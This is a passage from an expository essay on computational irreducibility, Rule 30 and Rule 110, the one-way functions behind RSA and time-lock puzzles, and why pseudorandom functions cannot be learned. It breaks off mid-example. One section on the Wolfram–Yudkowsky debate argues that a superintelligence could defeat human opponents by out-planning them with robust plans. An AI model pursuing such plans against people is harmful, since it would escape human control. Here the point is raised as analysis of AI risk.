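Suppose an efficient program *q* could determine, for every program *p*, whether *p* answers "no" within 2ⁿ steps when given its own text, where *n* is the length of that text. We can pad the text of *q* with meaningless comments until *q* finishes within this deadline, because 2ⁿ eventually exceeds every polynomial. If *q* then answers "yes" when given its own padded text, it is wrong, because it did not answer "no". If it answers "no", it is also wrong, because it answered "no" in time and the correct answer was therefore "yes". So no efficient program can answer the question for every *p*.

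This argument doesn't rely on P ≠ NP or any other unproved assumption. It also has consequences for more natural problems, such as chess on an *n*-by-*n* board. Without the rules that end long games in a draw, deciding who wins from a given position takes exponential time in the worst case.

The same proof works with other deadlines. No method that works for every program can find out what a program will have done after *T* steps in far fewer than *T* steps. Simulation is therefore close to the best possible general method. But particular programs may have shortcuts, as the fourth row of the Ackermann function does. Cryptographers who design time-lock puzzles, which are meant to take a set time to open, therefore have to assume that their chosen function has no shortcut.

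### Wolfram's computational irreducibility

Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can learn its outcome with much less work than running it takes. His main examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells whose colours all update at once according to a fixed rule.

Under Rule 30, if a cell and its right-hand neighbour are both white, the cell takes the colour of its left-hand neighbour. Otherwise, it takes the opposite of that neighbour's colour. With 1 for black and 0 for white, a single black cell grows into 111, then 11001, then 1101111, then 110010001. The column starting at the first cell begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and looks random as far as anyone has computed it.

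A process can look complicated without being irreducible. Rule 90, which makes a cell black if exactly one of its neighbours was black, produces an intricate pattern from a single black cell. But a formula gives the colour of any cell from the binary digits of its row and position, so we can find the colour of a cell in row one billion without simulating the earlier rows.

*Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization* (Grigoryan, 2026) lists Rule 30 among the processes that have no shortcut. Nobody had proved this in 2019, when Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether the *n*th cell of the centre column takes at least about *n* steps to compute. He offered another prize for settling whether the column ever starts to repeat.

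In the cellular automaton Rule 110, a white cell turns black if its right-hand neighbour is black, and a black cell turns white only if both its neighbours are black. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation, given a suitable starting row, so some questions about its long-run behaviour are undecidable.

Cook's construction ran exponentially slower than the computations it imitated, so his result doesn't by itself rule out shortcuts for predicting a fixed number of steps. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found a much faster construction and showed that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, which means every problem in P can be translated into such a prediction with little computation. If many processors working in parallel could predict Rule 110 exponentially faster than running it, they could speed up every efficient computation in the same way. Most specialists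 doubt this is possible, but no one has proved it impossible.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| No method gives a large shortcut for every program | Theorem |
| Rule 110 can carry out any computation | Theorem |
| Parallel computers can't forecast Rule 110 exponentially faster than it runs | Conjecture |
| The centre column of Rule 30 has no large shortcut | Conjecture |
| Most systems that don't look simple are irreducible | Wolfram's thesis, too vague to prove as it stands |

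A simulation can always be sped up a little. For example, a table that lists, for every block of 20 cells, the state of the middle ten cells five steps later lets a program advance five steps at a time. "Irreducible" can therefore only mean that no large speedup is possible.

Wolfram bases the last claim in the table on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost all processes that aren't obviously simple are equally sophisticated computations. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, he infers that a predictor would have to be "infinitely smarter" than such a system to jump straight to the outcome. The principle is plausible as a claim about what systems can compute, but we can infer less from it about how fast they compute. A pocket calculator with enough memory could run any program that a supercomputer can, but much more slowly.

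### Does irreducibility limit a superintelligence?

Wolfram repeatedly brought up irreducibility in a discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for arguing that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (*Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk*, 2024). Yudkowsky argued that AI systems could develop goals that conflict with human values and that aligning them is very hard. Wolfram questioned whether they would necessarily pursue goals in the way Yudkowsky fears.

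Wolfram seems to regard computational irreducibility as a limit on any intelligence. In *Stephen Wolfram On AI And Irreducible Complexity*, Pollack reports him as saying that even vastly superhuman insight can't overcome it. Pollack himself can't tell how much it would hold AI back in practice.

Many listeners thought Wolfram and Yudkowsky were talking past each other. In the comments on *thoughts after the wolfram and yudkowsky discussion*, one complained that Wolfram kept returning to irreducibility although Yudkowsky's argument probably didn't depend on it. This seems right, because a superintelligence could be dangerous even if irreducibility keeps it from foreseeing everything. It would only have to plan better than its human opponents, who face the same limit with less computing power. It could also choose plans that work however the unpredictable details turn out, as the pinball professionals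 do when they catch the ball.

Irreducibility also makes AI systems harder for people to predict. In *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment*, Wolfram says that because of this, any set of rules for constraining AIs will have unexpected consequences.

### Predictable facts about unpredictable processes

A process can be irreducible in its details while some facts about it are easy to predict. The pattern of Rule 30, for example, grows by one cell on each side at every step. From the third row onwards, the third cell from the left edge is always white, and the fourth alternates between white and black. Anyone can therefore give the colour of the fourth cell in row one trillion, though no known method can do the same for the centre cell.

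Busy Beaver researchers use such facts to follow machines that they could never run step by step. The bbchallenge wiki explains that simulating one former six-state champion requires finding the remainders when numbers far too large to write down are divided by 3. Researchers can use number theory to find these remainders without computing the numbers themselves, as with the last digit of A(4, *n*).

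Statistical facts may be predictable too. Nobody knows a quick way to tell whether the trillionth number in Antihydra's sequence is odd or even. But if odd and even numbers come up about equally often, as they appear to, the counter rises by half a point per step on average and should be near 500,000 after a million steps. If a fair coin toss decided whether each number was odd or even, a counter that had reached 100 would have about a one in 10²¹ chance of ever falling to −1 and halting. Researchers are therefore confident that Antihydra never halts, but this argument isn't a proof, because the sequence is deterministic.

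AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the folded shapes of many proteins without simulating how they fold. The final shape turned out to be far more predictable than the motion that leads to it. In the Reason interview *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI*, Wolfram says that language turned out to be easier to predict than people had thought, while scientific problems run straight into irreducibility. AlphaFold's success suggests that his claim about scientific problems is too sweeping.

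However, some short summaries are as hard to predict as the details. Whether a program ever halts is a yes-or-no question, but no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program. A forecaster has to find out case by case whether the fact they want is easy to predict. Our courier will have thirty parcels left after ten single-parcel deliveries whatever route she takes, but which door she visits eleventh depends on the route.

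### What a neural network can work out in one pass

A neural network's design also limits how many steps it can carry out one after another. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, sends its input through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all parts of the input in parallel but can start only after the layer below has finished. A model with 100 layers therefore does 100 rounds of work before it produces the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It does the same 100 rounds whether the question is about ten steps of Rule 110 or ten thousand.

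William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that some transformers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ in a single pass. Their result covers transformers with a fixed number of layers, whose internal numbers have a precision that grows only logarithmically with the length of the input. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve, using gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. Most specialists believe that TC⁰ is much smaller than P. If they are right, no transformer of this kind can forecast Rule 110 in one pass for rows and running times of every length.

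Some tasks that look sequential can be done in a few parallel rounds. Suppose a magician swaps five cups around 1,000 times and asks where each cup ended up. Following the swaps in order takes 1,000 steps. We can instead combine the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all in parallel. This leaves 500 rearrangements after one round, 250 after two, and only one after ten. Merrill and Sabharwal show in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that transformers can solve problems of this type if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. A network with 100 layers might therefore handle fairly long shuffles, though any fixed depth is believed to fail if the shuffle is long enough.

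The trick works because two rearrangements of five cups combine into a single rearrangement that is just as short to describe. Nobody knows a similarly short description of what thousands of steps of Rule 110 do to an arbitrary long row.

A language model can get around the limit by writing down intermediate steps, since each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a logarithmic number of written steps adds little power, but a polynomial number lets transformers solve exactly the problems in P. Such a model could forecast Rule 110 by writing out one row after another, but it would be simulating the automaton and would gain no shortcut.

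What the model writes matters as well as how much. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), also by Merrill and Sabharwal, studies blank filler tokens, which give a transformer more room for parallel work but record no intermediate results. A transformer given only these tokens still can't solve problems outside TC⁰.

These theorems describe what a transformer could do with ideal settings, but training may not find those settings, especially if the training examples leave out the intermediate steps.

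Wolfram's *Future of Science Technology QA October 31 2025 Transcript* (2025) points out that neither people nor language models manage to run code in their heads, but that language models can call outside software to run it. Running ten thousand steps of Rule 110 this way is much faster than writing out every row as text, though the software still has to compute the rows.

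## How can a function be easy to compute and hard to reverse?

Multiplying two primes is easier than recovering them from their product, even when the primes are small. Multiplying 61 by 53 on paper takes about a minute, but finding the two primes whose product is 3,233 takes some trial and error.

### One-way functions

A one-way function is a function that is efficient to compute but that no efficient algorithm inverts on random inputs, except with negligible probability. *Weak Zero-Knowledge and One-Way Functions* (2026) states the second condition as an inequality. In slightly simpler notation, every efficient algorithm A, even one that tosses coins, must satisfy

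Pr[ *f*(A(*f*(*x*))) = *f*(*x*) ] ≤ ν(*n*).

Here someone draws *x* at random from all strings of *n* bits and gives A only the output *f*(*x*). A succeeds if it returns any input with that output, even if it isn't *x*. The function ν is negligible, meaning it eventually falls below 1/*n*ᶜ for every fixed power *c*. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/*n*¹⁰⁰ is not.

Destroying information doesn't make a function one-way, because A can invert the function by finding any input that gives the same output. If a function turns every input into a row of zeros, its output contains no information about *x*, but A can invert it by returning any string.

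The definition also guarantees that *f* is hard to reverse only for random inputs. If an attacker knows that *x* is one of forty addresses, she can compute *f* for all forty and see which output matches.

Multiplying two random whole numbers isn't quite one-way. The product is even three times in four, and an algorithm can then answer "2 and half the product". But multiplication may still be a weak one-way function, meaning that every efficient algorithm fails on at least some minimum share of inputs. That share may shrink as the input length *n* grows, but no faster than 1/*n*ᶜ for some constant *c*. In 1982 Andrew Yao showed how to convert a weak one-way function into a standard one by applying it to many independent inputs at once. If every efficient algorithm fails at least 10 per cent of the time on a single input, an algorithm that attacks 200 inputs separately will invert all of them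 less than once in a billion attempts. Yao proved that attacking them together doesn't improve the success rate enough to make the function easy to invert.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Doing so would be at least as hard as proving P ≠ NP, which was still an open problem in December 2026. That month, Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advised readers not to expect AI to settle the problem soon.

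Cryptographers therefore rely on functions that have survived many attempts to invert them, but this evidence can be misleading. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* (2022) recounts that Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) called the Vigenère cipher "unbreakable" in 1868, after mathematicians had attacked it for more than three centuries. But a German infantry officer had published a way to break it five years earlier.

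Leonid Levin found a specific function that is one-way if any function is. It treats the first few bits of its input as a short program, runs that program on the rest for a limited time, and outputs the result. If a one-way function exists, some short program computes it, and a random input will start with that program often enough to make Levin's function weakly one-way. Yao's method then turns it into a fully one-way function.

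Levin's function is artificial, but *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) links one-way functions to the more natural problem of finding the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a certain time. Liu and Pass prove that one-way functions exist if and only if every efficient algorithm gets this length wrong for a noticeable share of random strings.

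### RSA and its trapdoor

A trapdoor function is a one-way function that anyone with a secret piece of information can easily invert. The best-known candidate is RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published in 1977. A small worked example from Cornell College starts with the secret primes 61 and 53. Their product, *n* = 3233, and the exponent 17 are public.

Anyone can encrypt a message, written as a number below 3233, by raising it to the power 17 and keeping the remainder after division by 3233. If the message is 65, the quickest way is to square repeatedly and keep only the remainder at each step:

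| Power of 65 | Calculation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 65² | 65 × 65 | 992 |
| 65⁴ | 992 × 992 | 1232 |
| 65⁸ | 1232 × 1232 | 1547 |
| 65¹⁶ | 1547 × 1547 | 789 |
| 65¹⁷ | 789 × 65 | 2790 |

The encrypted message is 2790. To reverse this, an eavesdropper has to find a number whose 17th power leaves the remainder 2790.

Someone who knows the factors can compute (61 − 1) × (53 − 1) = 3120. Euclid's algorithm then quickly finds the secret exponent, 2753, which leaves the remainder 1 when multiplied by 17 and divided by 3120, because 17 × 2753 = 46,801 = 15 × 3120 + 1. Raising 2790 to the power 2753 and keeping the remainder after division by 3233 gives back 65. With repeated squaring, this takes only 15 multiplications.

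This works because of a theorem by Pierre de Fermat. If a prime *p* doesn't divide a number, the number raised to the power *p* − 1 leaves the remainder 1 after division by *p*. 3120 is a multiple of both 60 and 52, so 65³¹²⁰ leaves the remainder 1 after division by 61 and by 53, and therefore also by their product, 3233. Encrypting and then decrypting raises 65 to the power 46,801. This equals the product of fifteen copies of 65³¹²⁰ and one more 65, so the remainder is 65.

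The toy version offers no security, because an eavesdropper who divides 3233 by each prime in turn reaches 53 on the sixteenth attempt. But real RSA keys commonly have 2,048 bits, and about 10³⁰⁵ primes are short enough to be the smaller factor. Much better methods than trial division exist. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reports that an engineer used the AI model Claude to help break an 896-bit challenge, though rumours of a 2,048-bit break appear to have been false.

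Anyone who can factor *n* can break RSA, but nobody knows whether there is also a way to break it without factoring *n*. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that inverting a related function, which squares the message instead of raising it to the power 17, is as hard as factoring.

The toy numbers show how his proof works. Suppose someone has a program that finds square roots in this arithmetic. We secretly choose 65, square it to get 992, and give the program only 992. Four numbers below 3233 have squares that leave the remainder 992: 65, 118, 3115 and 3168. The program's answer can't depend on which one we chose, so half the time it will return 118 or 3115. If it returns 118, we subtract 65 and get 53, which is one of the secret factors. If it returns 3115, the difference is 3050, whose greatest common divisor with 3233 is 61, the other factor. A fast program for square roots would therefore give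 us a fast way to factor.

Cryptographers call this kind of argument a reduction. It proves that Rabin's function is one-way if factoring is hard, but the hardness of factoring remains an assumption.

### Searching for the input of a hash

The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint of 256 bits. It mixes the input through 64 rounds of simple operations on bits. It has no known trapdoor, and no published method finds an input with a given random fingerprint much faster than trying inputs one after another.

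If the outputs behave like random strings, each attempt has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of producing the right fingerprint, so the search takes about 2²⁵⁶, or 1.16 × 10⁷⁷, attempts. An attacker making 10²¹ attempts a second, roughly the combined rate of all the world's Bitcoin miners, would need about 3.7 × 10⁴⁸ years. The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. With a machine a trillion times faster, the attacker would still need about 3.7 × 10³⁶ years.

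This calculation rules out only exhaustive search. An attacker might find a shortcut through the 64 rounds, and nobody has proved that there isn't one. If the input is an eight-digit number, a laptop can try all 100 million possibilities in minutes.

### Hard-core bits

Inverting a function means recovering a whole input, but a predictor may only need to guess one bit of it. The output of a one-way function can reveal many of the input's bits. For example, if *g* is one-way, so is the function that splits its input into two halves, outputs the first half unchanged and applies *g* to the second.

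A hard-core bit of a function *f* is easy to compute from *x*, but no efficient algorithm can guess it from *f*(*x*) with more than a negligible advantage over a coin toss. In 1989 Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin found a way to get one from any one-way function. Their method uses a public random string *r* of the same length as *x*. The hard-core bit is 1 if *x* has an odd number of ones in the positions where *r* has a 1, and 0 otherwise. For example, if *x* is 1011 and *r* is 0110, the relevant positions are the second and third, where *x* has 0 and 1, so the bit is 1.

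The proof is a reduction. Suppose an algorithm sees *f*(*x*) and *r* and guesses the bit correctly for 90 per cent of all choices of *r*. To find the first bit of *x*, we run the algorithm with a random *r*, flip the first bit of *r*, and run it again. If both guesses are correct, they differ exactly when the first bit of *x* is 1. Both are correct at least 80 per cent of the time, so we can repeat this with new choices of *r* and take the majority result. Doing the same for every other position recovers all of *x*, which contradicts the assumption that *f* is one-way.

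This simple version works only if the guesses are right more than 75 per cent of the time. Goldreich and Levin's full proof needs a more elaborate choice of questions, but it works for any non-negligible advantage over chance.

### Pseudorandom generators

A pseudorandom generator efficiently stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from random. The simplest way to build one starts with a one-way permutation *f*, a one-way function that matches each *n*-bit input with a different *n*-bit output. If the seed *s* is random, then *f*(*s*) is also perfectly random, since *f* only shuffles the possible strings. Liu and Pass describe the standard generator, which outputs *f*(*s*), the random string *r*, and one or more hard-core bits. If *s* and *r* are 256 bits each, a generator with one hard-core bit turns 512 random bits into 513 bits that look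 random.

To get more bits, we can output the hard-core bit, replace *s* by *f*(*s*), and repeat. After a million rounds, we have a million bits that look random. Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Levin and Michael Luby proved that any one-way function can be turned into a pseudorandom generator, though their construction is much more complicated than this one. Conversely, pseudorandom generators can't exist without one-way functions.

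A generator that stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits adds no entropy, so the output has at most 256 bits of entropy. A predictor with unlimited time could test all 2²⁵⁶ seeds against the first thousand bits, normally find only one that fits, and use it to predict the other 999,000 bits perfectly. The first thousand bits normally contain all the information needed for the prediction, but an efficient predictor can't use it.

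A pseudorandom generator defeats all efficient predictors on almost every seed, whereas a sequence made by flipping one predictor's guesses is guaranteed to defeat only that predictor.

### Yao's theorem

Cryptographers define pseudorandomness by tests, but forecasters want to know whether they can guess what comes next. In 1982 Yao proved that a string passes every efficient test exactly when no efficient predictor can guess its next bit from the preceding bits with a non-negligible advantage over chance.

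A test here is any efficient algorithm that reads a whole string and outputs 1 or 0. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 on strings from the generator and how often it does so on truly random strings.

A good predictor is easy to turn into a good test. If a predictor guesses the 400th bit of the generator's strings correctly 60 per cent of the time, the test runs the predictor on the first 399 bits of a string and outputs 1 if the guess matches the 400th. The test outputs 1 for 60 per cent of the generator's strings but only 50 per cent of random ones, so it has an advantage of 0.1.

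The other direction uses a hybrid argument, which considers strings that are partly from the generator and partly random. Suppose a test for strings of 1,000 bits outputs 1 for 50 per cent of random strings and 51 per cent of the generator's strings, an advantage of 0.01. We replace the random bits with the generator's bits one at a time, starting from the left. If the frequency rises evenly, we get:

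| String | How often the test outputs 1 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 random bits | 50.000% |
| 399 bits from the generator, then 601 random bits | 50.399% |
| 400 bits from the generator, then 600 random bits | 50.400% |
| 1,000 bits from the generator | 51.000% |

The frequency rises by a total of 0.01 over 1,000 steps, so at least one step must raise it by 0.00001 or more. In this example, that step is the one that replaces the 400th bit, and we can use it to predict that bit.

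1. The predictor sees the first 399 bits from the generator. It tosses a coin to choose a candidate for the 400th bit and fills the last 600 places with random bits.
2. It runs the test on the result. If the test outputs 1, it predicts the candidate. If the test outputs 0, it predicts the opposite bit.
3. When the candidate is right, the string has 400 bits from the generator, so the test outputs 1 with probability 0.50400.
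4. A random 400th bit is right half the time and wrong half the time, and the overall probability is then 0.50399. When the candidate is wrong, the probability must therefore be 0.50398.
5. The predictor is correct with probability ½ × 0.50400 + ½ × (1 − 0.50398) = 0.50001.

An advantage of 0.00001 means about ten extra correct guesses in a million. That is enough for the theorem, because a non-negligible advantage divided by the length of the string is still non-negligible. But the loss matters in practice, because to be sure that no test has an advantage above 0.01, the designer of this generator would have to know that no predictor has an advantage of even 0.00001 on any bit.

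Yao's theorem holds no matter how the predictor works. If a neural network learned to predict the next bit even slightly better than chance, it would have broken the generator, whether or not anyone understood how.

### Pseudorandom functions

To read the trillionth bit from a simple pseudorandom generator, we may have to compute all the earlier ones. A pseudorandom function gives quick access to any part of a far larger supply of pseudorandom bits. A secret key selects the function, and no efficient observer can distinguish the function's outputs from those of a random function, even if the observer chooses each input after seeing the earlier outputs.

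A truly random function on 256-bit inputs would need a table with 2²⁵⁶ rows, which nobody could store. In 1984 Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to imitate such a table with a short key and a generator that doubles the length of its seed.

Their construction is a binary tree with the key at the root. Applying the generator to the key gives a string twice as long. The left half goes to the left branch and the right half to the right branch, and each half is the seed for the next level. To evaluate the function, we start at the root and read the input bit by bit, going left for 0 and right for 1. The string we reach at the end is the output.

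For example, take this toy generator, which is far too small to be secure:

| Seed | Left half | Right half |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 01 | 11 |
| 01 | 11 | 00 |
| 10 | 00 | 01 |
| 11 | 10 | 01 |

Suppose the key is 10 and the input is 101. The first bit is 1, so we take the right half for seed 10, which is 01. The second bit is 0, so we take the left half for seed 01, which is 11. The third bit is 1, so we take the right half for seed 11, which gives the output, 01.

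For a 256-bit input, the full tree has 2²⁵⁶ end points, but we only have to follow one path of 256 steps.

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali prove that the function is secure with another hybrid argument. They replace the tree's pseudorandom strings with truly random ones, level by level. An observer who asks about a million inputs visits at most a million places on each level, so there are at most 256 million replacements. If she could tell the function from a random one with an advantage of 0.01, then at least one replacement would let her tell the generator's output from random strings with an advantage of about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. This advantage is tiny but, as in Yao's theorem, non-negligible as the sizes grow.

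Suppose the courier with forty parcels enters each day's date into such a function and visits the bakery first if the output's first bit is 1. If the function is secure, data from five hundred earlier mornings doesn't help the AI system predict tomorrow's decision. A colleague who has the key can predict the decision for any date.

### The one-time pad

An attacker with unlimited computing power could break every method described so far by searching through all the keys or seeds. That attacker still couldn't break the one-time pad, a cipher whose key is random, the same length as the message, and never reused.

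Suppose the courier wants to send the word EAST. She shifts each letter forward in the alphabet by its own random amount from 0 to 25, starting again at A after Z. With the shifts 3, 17, 8 and 22, EAST becomes HRAP. An eavesdropper with an infinitely fast computer can try all 456,976 possible combinations of shifts, but this only produces every possible four-letter string once. The shifts 11, 13, 8 and 22 turn WEST into HRAP too, and those shifts were just as likely.

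If the eavesdropper thought there was a 70 per cent chance that the message was EAST before seeing HRAP, she should still think so afterwards. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that this kind of secrecy is possible only if the key has at least as much entropy as the message. The sender and the receiver therefore have to share a new random letter for every letter they send. If they use the same key twice, the eavesdropper can subtract one encrypted message from the other, which cancels the key and reveals how the two messages differ.

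A pseudorandom generator avoids the need for long keys. The courier and her colleague can share a random 256-bit seed, stretch it into millions of bits, and use the result as a pad. But an eavesdropper with unlimited time could try all 2²⁵⁶ seeds, and for a long message probably only one would give readable text. The secrecy of the stretched pad therefore depends on a hardness assumption, unlike that of a true one-time pad, which has been proved.

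### Time-lock puzzles

A trapdoor also lets someone create a prediction task that is quick for her and slow for everyone else. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner wanted to encrypt a message so that nobody could read it until a set time had passed (*Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, 1996). A bidder could seal a bid until an auction closed, or a diarist could lock her diaries for fifty years.

Rivest and colleagues explain that encrypting a message with a short key is an unreliable way to keep it secret for a chosen time. The key would be short enough for a computer to find by exhaustive search in that time, but a thousand computers could divide the keys among themselves and finish a thousand times sooner, and a single computer might get lucky and find the key early.

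They use repeated squaring instead. The solver squares a number *a*, keeps the remainder after division by *n* = *pq*, then does the same to that remainder, for *t* squarings in all. The final remainder is that of *a* raised to the power 2ᵗ. The puzzle's creator encrypts the message with a secret key, adds the final remainder to the key, and publishes the sum along with *n*, *a* and *t*. The solver needs each square before computing the next, so extra computers hardly help.

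The creator knows the primes *p* and *q*, so she can take a shortcut. She computes φ = (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), divides 2ᵗ by φ, and raises *a* to the power of the remainder, which is much smaller than 2ᵗ.

With the RSA numbers from before, suppose *n* = 3233, *a* = 65 and *t* = 1,000,000. The solver has to square a million times. The creator knows that φ = 3120 and needs only about twenty squarings to find that 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ leaves the remainder 16 after division by 3120. The answer is therefore the remainder of 65¹⁶ after division by 3233, which is 789. These numbers are so small that the solver would soon notice the squares repeating every twelve steps. Rivest and colleagues expect randomly chosen large primes to avoid such short cycles.

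For a realistic puzzle, suppose the solver can do a million squarings a second and the creator wants to delay her for thirty days. The puzzle must then take her about 2.6 trillion squarings. With a 2,048-bit *n*, the creator needs only a few thousand multiplications, which take a fraction of a second.

No one has proved that the puzzle guarantees the delay. Someone who factored *n* could use the creator's shortcut, and there might be an undiscovered way to speed up repeated squaring. The real time also depends on how fast the solver's machine is and when she starts computing. For these reasons, Rivest and colleagues suggest using the puzzles mainly for delays of less than a month.

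For exact timing, they prefer trusted agents who publish a new secret every hour. Each agent chooses the last secret first and computes the earlier ones by repeatedly applying a one-way function. When an agent publishes the noon secret, anyone can compute the eleven o'clock secret from it, but only the agent can compute the one o'clock secret.

In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle that required about 80 trillion squarings, and he expected it to take 35 years to solve. Twenty years later he congratulated the people who had just solved it in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*. Bernard Fabrot finished first, after about three and a half years on a desktop computer, and a team led by Simon Peffers took about two months with specially programmed hardware. They found faster ways to do each squaring, but they still had to do all 80 trillion in order.

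## Which functions can no efficient learner learn from examples?

A learner sees some of a function's inputs with their outputs and has to guess the output for a new input. It doesn't have to invert the function. Leslie Valiant defined this task precisely in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984).

### Learning from random examples

A learner receives examples of an unknown function *f* from a known class. Each example is an input drawn at random from some distribution, together with its correct output. From these, the learner must produce a program *h* that approximates *f*. The class is efficiently learnable if one algorithm works for every *f* in the class and every distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, *h* must be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new inputs from the same distribution. The algorithm's running time must be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the sizes of the input and of *f*.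 The program *h* can have a different form from *f*.

Suppose the courier rings the doorbell only when certain conditions all hold, for example when a parcel needs a signature and it is before noon. The AI system knows 20 yes-or-no facts about each delivery. A rule can require each fact to be true, require it to be false or ignore it, so there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible rules. A simple learner starts with all 40 possible requirements, two for each fact, and crosses out any that weren't met on a delivery when the courier rang.

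Five hundred random deliveries are enough. A rule that is wrong more than 5 per cent of the time has a probability of at most 0.95⁵⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻¹², of agreeing with all 500. Even with 3.5 billion rules, the chance that any such rule agrees with all 500 is below 3 per cent.

The same calculation works for a pseudorandom function with a 256-bit key. About 3,600 random examples would very probably rule out every key whose function is wrong more than 5 per cent of the time. But as with the seed of a pseudorandom generator, only a learner with unlimited time could try every key.

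### Why a pseudorandom function can't be learned

Suppose an efficient learner could study examples of a pseudorandom function and then guess the first bit of its output on new inputs with 60 per cent accuracy. As in the easy half of Yao's theorem, we could turn the learner into a test, here of whether an unknown function is pseudorandom or truly random:

1. Choose random inputs, look up the unknown function's outputs, and give both to the learner.
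2. Run the learner's program *h* on 1,000 new inputs, and count how often it guesses the first bit correctly.
3. Answer "pseudorandom" if it is right at least 550 times, and otherwise "random".

If the function is truly random, its outputs on new inputs are independent of the examples, so *h* is right about 500 times. It gets 550 or more right in fewer than one in a thousand trials. If the function is pseudorandom, *h* is right about 600 times. The test therefore distinguishes the two almost every time, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function.

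The argument still holds if the learner chooses its own inputs. Any one-way function can be used to build a pseudorandom function that small circuits can compute. So if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn every function that small circuits can compute.

Many functions can still be learned efficiently. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) point out in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* that more restricted learning tasks are more likely to have efficient algorithms.

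### Formulas, automata and small networks

In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994), Michael Kearns and Valiant proved that much simpler classes are also hard to learn. One of their proofs uses RSA.

Anyone with a public RSA key can make labelled examples. With the toy key from before, we can pick the message 65, encrypt it as 2790, and label 2790 "odd" because 65 is odd. A learner that could predict this label for new ciphertexts would reveal one bit of other people's messages. Researchers had already shown that guessing this bit with a non-negligible advantage is enough to recover the whole message.

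Decryption raises the ciphertext 2790 to the power 2753, which seems too complicated for a simple formula. Kearns and Valiant therefore put the repeated squares of the ciphertext into the input. Since 2753 = 2048 + 512 + 128 + 64 + 1, the unknown function only has to multiply five of the twelve numbers supplied, take the remainder, and determine whether it is odd. A formula of polynomial length can do this for keys of any size, so an efficient learner for such formulas would break RSA.

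A finite automaton is a machine that reads its input once, from left to right, with a fixed amount of memory. Learning automata from random examples is also hard under the same assumptions. But Dana Angluin showed in 1987 that a learner can find an automaton efficiently if it can ask whether the automaton accepts strings of its choice and gets a counterexample whenever it proposes a wrong automaton. Choosing which inputs to ask about doesn't help a learner with pseudorandom functions, however.

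Kearns and Valiant's results also covered some neural networks with few layers, whose neurons output only 0 or 1. Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov (2009) showed that even one hidden layer of such neurons is hard to learn if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. Sitan Chen, Aravind Gollakota, Klivans and Raghu Meka (2022) proved that two hidden layers of the neurons that modern networks use are hard to learn, even when the inputs follow a bell curve and the labels contain no errors. Their proof also assumes that a lattice problem is hard.

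### One neuron that can compute anything efficient

Hardness results like these concern what training can find, which is separate from what a network can represent. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Magen, Joshi and Vardi, 2026) shows how much the two can differ.

The model has a single neuron. It multiplies each bit it reads by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is zero or more and 0 otherwise. It then appends this output to its input and runs again, much as a language model does with each token it writes.

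Magen and colleagues prove that this neuron can carry out any efficient computation. For a circuit with *n* inputs and *s* gates, it needs on the order of *ns* + *s*² weights and *s*² steps, after a fixed rearrangement of the input. The neuron uses the same weights at every step, and each weight applies to the bit a fixed distance back, so two connections that spanned the same distance would have to share a weight. The proof avoids this by spacing out the gates so that no two pairs are the same distance apart. For example, four gates can go at steps 1, 2, 5 and 7, since their pairwise distances are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6.

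The neuron can be learned efficiently from examples that include every intermediate output, because each step gives a simple inequality that the weights must satisfy, and standard methods can solve all the inequalities together. If the examples include only the input and the final answer, no efficient algorithm can learn the neuron, provided that one-way functions exist, because with suitable weights it computes a pseudorandom function.

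To illustrate the first case, Magen and colleagues trained an ordinary network that classified small photographs with 72.15 per cent accuracy. They recorded all its intermediate values on 4,000 images and used them to train a version of the single neuron. Training took about five minutes, and the trained version gave the same answer as the original network on about 99.5 per cent of new images. They had told the learner how the original network was wired, so it had to find only the weights.

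The courier's five hundred rounds resemble examples that contain only final answers. They record which doors she went to, but not how she decided.

### Parity functions

A parity function outputs 1 if the input has an odd number of ones in a secret set of positions, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the inputs have three bits, and the examples are 110 → 1, 011 → 1 and 111 → 0. Let *s*₁ be 1 if the first position is in the secret set and 0 if it isn't, and define *s*₂ and *s*₃ in the same way. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, the examples become three equations:

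- *s*₁ + *s*₂ = 1
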